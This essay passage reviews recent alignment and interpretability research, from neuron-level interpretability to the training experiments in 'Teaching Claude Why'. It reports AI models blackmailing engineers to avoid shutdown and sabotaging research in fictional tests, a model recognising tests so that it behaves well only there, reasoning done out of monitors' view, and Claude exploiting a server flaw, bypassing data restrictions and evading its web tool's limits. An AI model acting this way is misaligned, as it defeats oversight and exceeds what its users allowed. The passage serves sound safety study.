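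In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author, had argued with Yudkowsky about transparency in 2013.

Cammarata's colleagues tried to predict what neurons would do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text usually has nothing to do with the description. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with guesses based on the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.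 They accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

A neuron can also look more confusing than it is if researchers look only at what makes it fire. In a transformer, the layers pass along a running list of numbers, and each neuron adds one fixed pattern to the list, scaled by how strongly it fires. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, done for an Anthropic fellowship programme. One neuron fires for two unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but both times it pushes the model towards the word "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

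They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is spread out but still readable.

### From neurons to goals

Understanding most of a network's neurons is far from enough to identify its goals. If a computation runs through 20 neurons, and each has an independent 90% chance of being understood, the chance that all 20 are understood is only about 12% (0.9²⁰).

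The number of neurons needed for each prediction also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token (a word or a piece of one) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. The larger model uses a smaller share of its neurons, 21.5% instead of 37.9%, but has 36 times as many in total. A person reading one neuron label a second would need more than three days to read the labels for a single token in the larger model. AI agents could read them much faster, but then people would have to trust the agents.

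The interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have stopped making complete understanding of neural networks their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on particular safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. Both teams now consider other work more urgent, though neither has shown that complete understanding is impossible.

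Partial understanding of a model can be very useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions), the rate was unexpectedly 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%, which nobody could have learned from the test scores alone. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the true rate may have been higher.

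Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A network can therefore become harder to follow as it becomes more capable, even while the tools for reading its neurons improve.

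### Would a hand-built AI be easier to read?

The early objection that networks are hard to read compared them with an alternative that nobody had built. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, argues that an equally capable hand-built system might be no easier to read. A program with as much knowledge as a language model would have to store it somewhere, and Minsky had already warned that written rules interact in unexpected ways as their number grows. A network at least repeats a few simple operations, so a tool that works on one neuron can work on millions of others.

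Programmers, though, can leave notes about what each part of a program is for and can try to keep its goals in one place, while gradient descent does neither. Nobody can compare the two approaches by experiment without a hand-built system as capable as a language model, and MIRI's failed search for a transparent alternative suggests that this won't change soon.

The claim that neural networks are opaque and hard to make transparent is weaker than it was, but it isn't refuted. Their parts are far more readable than people thought in 2008, or even in 2023. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure by labelling neurons, and a much lower number would restore some of the old pessimism. Very little of the objection would remain if auditors could inspect a new model's internals and correctly predict how it would behave in untested situations.

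### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, and that some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's own models did this and how to stop it.

They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it was ordinary chat, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own, using software tools. This is close to Yudkowsky's point in 2013 that a statistical guarantee holds only for new cases drawn from the same source as the old ones. Adding descriptions of tools to the old chat exercises substantially reduced the bad behaviour, even though the tools were no help with the task.

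For most of their experiments the team gave older Claude models extra training on different sets of examples. They had trained these models before publishing the dilemmas, so the models couldn't have read about them. Then they measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to temptation in three tests, which offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Size in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
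|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model thousands of correct decisions in nearly the same situation as the tests did surprisingly little. Including the reasons for those decisions helped much more. In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. These examples looked least like the tests, but they worked as well as a set of the other material 28 times as large.

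The rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's "constitution", a statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team left out the rewriting, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. They suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and further reinforcement learning didn't undo the improvement.

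So training on reasons can carry over to very different cases. But the experiments also support the old worry about training that only looks successful. Training directly on similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time on three fictional tests could still behave worse elsewhere.

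Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Failures also happen outside fictional tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
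- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have
- worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token
- used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The agent's behavior looks more like persistence at a task than an attempt to hurt people. But someone who asks for data usually doesn't want the agent to break in to get it, so the agent has still failed to learn what people want.

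These failures don't mean that present models have terrible values overall. Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical person would want, he would probably choose Claude, though he thought it would be close. He was still very worried about future models.

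His two opinions are compatible. Yudkowsky expected the worst errors to appear only when an AI became powerful enough to do things its makers hadn't considered, and tests on today's models can't rule that out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers. But it lists two important limitations: the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

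The evidence supports the claim that learned values often fail outside the training cases, but not that they must. The best counterevidence would be models that behaved well in audits their developers had never seen, while their ability to recognize the test was suppressed, and that kept doing so as they became much more capable.

### Knowing what people value

GPT-4 gave sensible answers to most moral questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Some people thought this should make MIRI more optimistic. MIRI's defenders answered that nobody there had doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, only that it would care about them.

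Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought this answer left something out. He separated the problem of specifying what people value from the problem of getting an AI to pursue it. Solving the first means producing a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and solving the second means getting an AI to pursue the outcomes that this function rates highly. He argued that MIRI's writers had expected both to be hard and that GPT-4 had made the first look much easier, though he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about people. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when people ask it whether an outcome is good, whereas an AI that understands values only privately might lie about them or say nothing.

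He had good evidence about what MIRI's writers expected. In an old essay by Yudkowsky, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie gets her out without keeping her safe, because the person specified only her distance from the building. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". A year later he discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a story about AI, and the first difficulty he mentioned was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

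Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought, since 1996, that it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model such things accurately. Soares remembered people saying that an AI could of course learn about human values from Wikipedia, "but the hard bit is in making it care".

The reply is right about understanding, since Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter already said that an AI might know exactly what its makers meant and still not act on it. But in 2013 he doubted Steinhardt's suggestion that an AI would form the right concept of what people really want. Language models far short of superintelligence now have a concept of this that is good enough for most everyday questions. Barnett also quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's who admitted that neither of them had expected AI to handle language this well before it could match people at science.

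But judging everyday outcomes as well as a person does may not be enough for a powerful AI. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one terrible plan in 10,000. If it sees ten terrible plans, the chance that it approves any of them is about 0.1%. If an AI searches through a million terrible plans for one that the judge will approve, it will find about 100 on average. Barnett might answer that people have the same weakness, but people don't usually have to judge plans that a superintelligence has chosen to impress them.

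The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* partly support both sides. Claude Sonnet 4 could write excellent advice about ethical dilemmas, at least with prompting and revision, but in 22% of the tests it didn't follow that kind of advice itself. This is a fairly clear case of a system that can describe good behaviour without reliably choosing it. But training the model on its own advice cut the rate to about 1%, so its knowledge of human values helped change its behaviour. The early writers seem to have underestimated how much of this knowledge a network would pick up from ordinary text, and how early.

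### Building a successor without reading its weights

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to improve itself by understanding its own code, which seemed to put neural networks at a disadvantage. But networks now help to build better networks much as human researchers do, by writing training data, suggesting methods, running experiments and keeping what works. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave advice that was used to improve Claude Sonnet 4, and it did not have to understand any of its own weights to do so.

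Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents much more of the research to do. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Each worked on one kind of failure at a time, such as deception or flattering the user, and repeated roughly the same process:

1. It searches the scientific literature and proposes a training method.
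2. It trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
3. It checks whether the model has improved on safety tests while keeping most of its general ability, and uses the results to choose what to try next.

The agents worked on ten kinds of failure. Their best methods also helped on a test the agents hadn't used for development, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve the results.

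The comparison uses the agents' best methods, so it doesn't show that a typical attempt beats an expert. The team also chose failures that public tests can measure. They point out that automated research could be dangerous where people have to judge the results themselves and may miss mistakes. Improving a finished model on a known weakness is also a much smaller job than designing its successor, and people chose both the weaknesses and the tests.

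Anthropic nevertheless introduces the work with the phrase "As AI begins to build itself", and says that automating alignment research is increasingly important if safety is to keep pace. In an earlier experiment, the company had Claude look for ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones. Its August risk report also updates its safety policy's threshold for automating AI research.

The claim that self-improvement needs readable code is much weaker than it looked in 2000, because networks can already help build better networks without it. How far this can go is still unknown. Yudkowsky would have been right about the bottleneck if each gain from AI-run research led to a smaller one, and progress resumed only when models could understand and edit their own weights.

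His related worry, that nobody could check whether a rewritten network still had the same goal, has also weakened a little. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models before and after extra training, and used the differences to find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted. They also applied this approach to "unlearning" methods, which developers sometimes use to make a model forget dangerous information. But most of the methods they tested seem to hide the information instead of removing it, so a developer who looked only at the model's answers would wrongly think it had forgotten.
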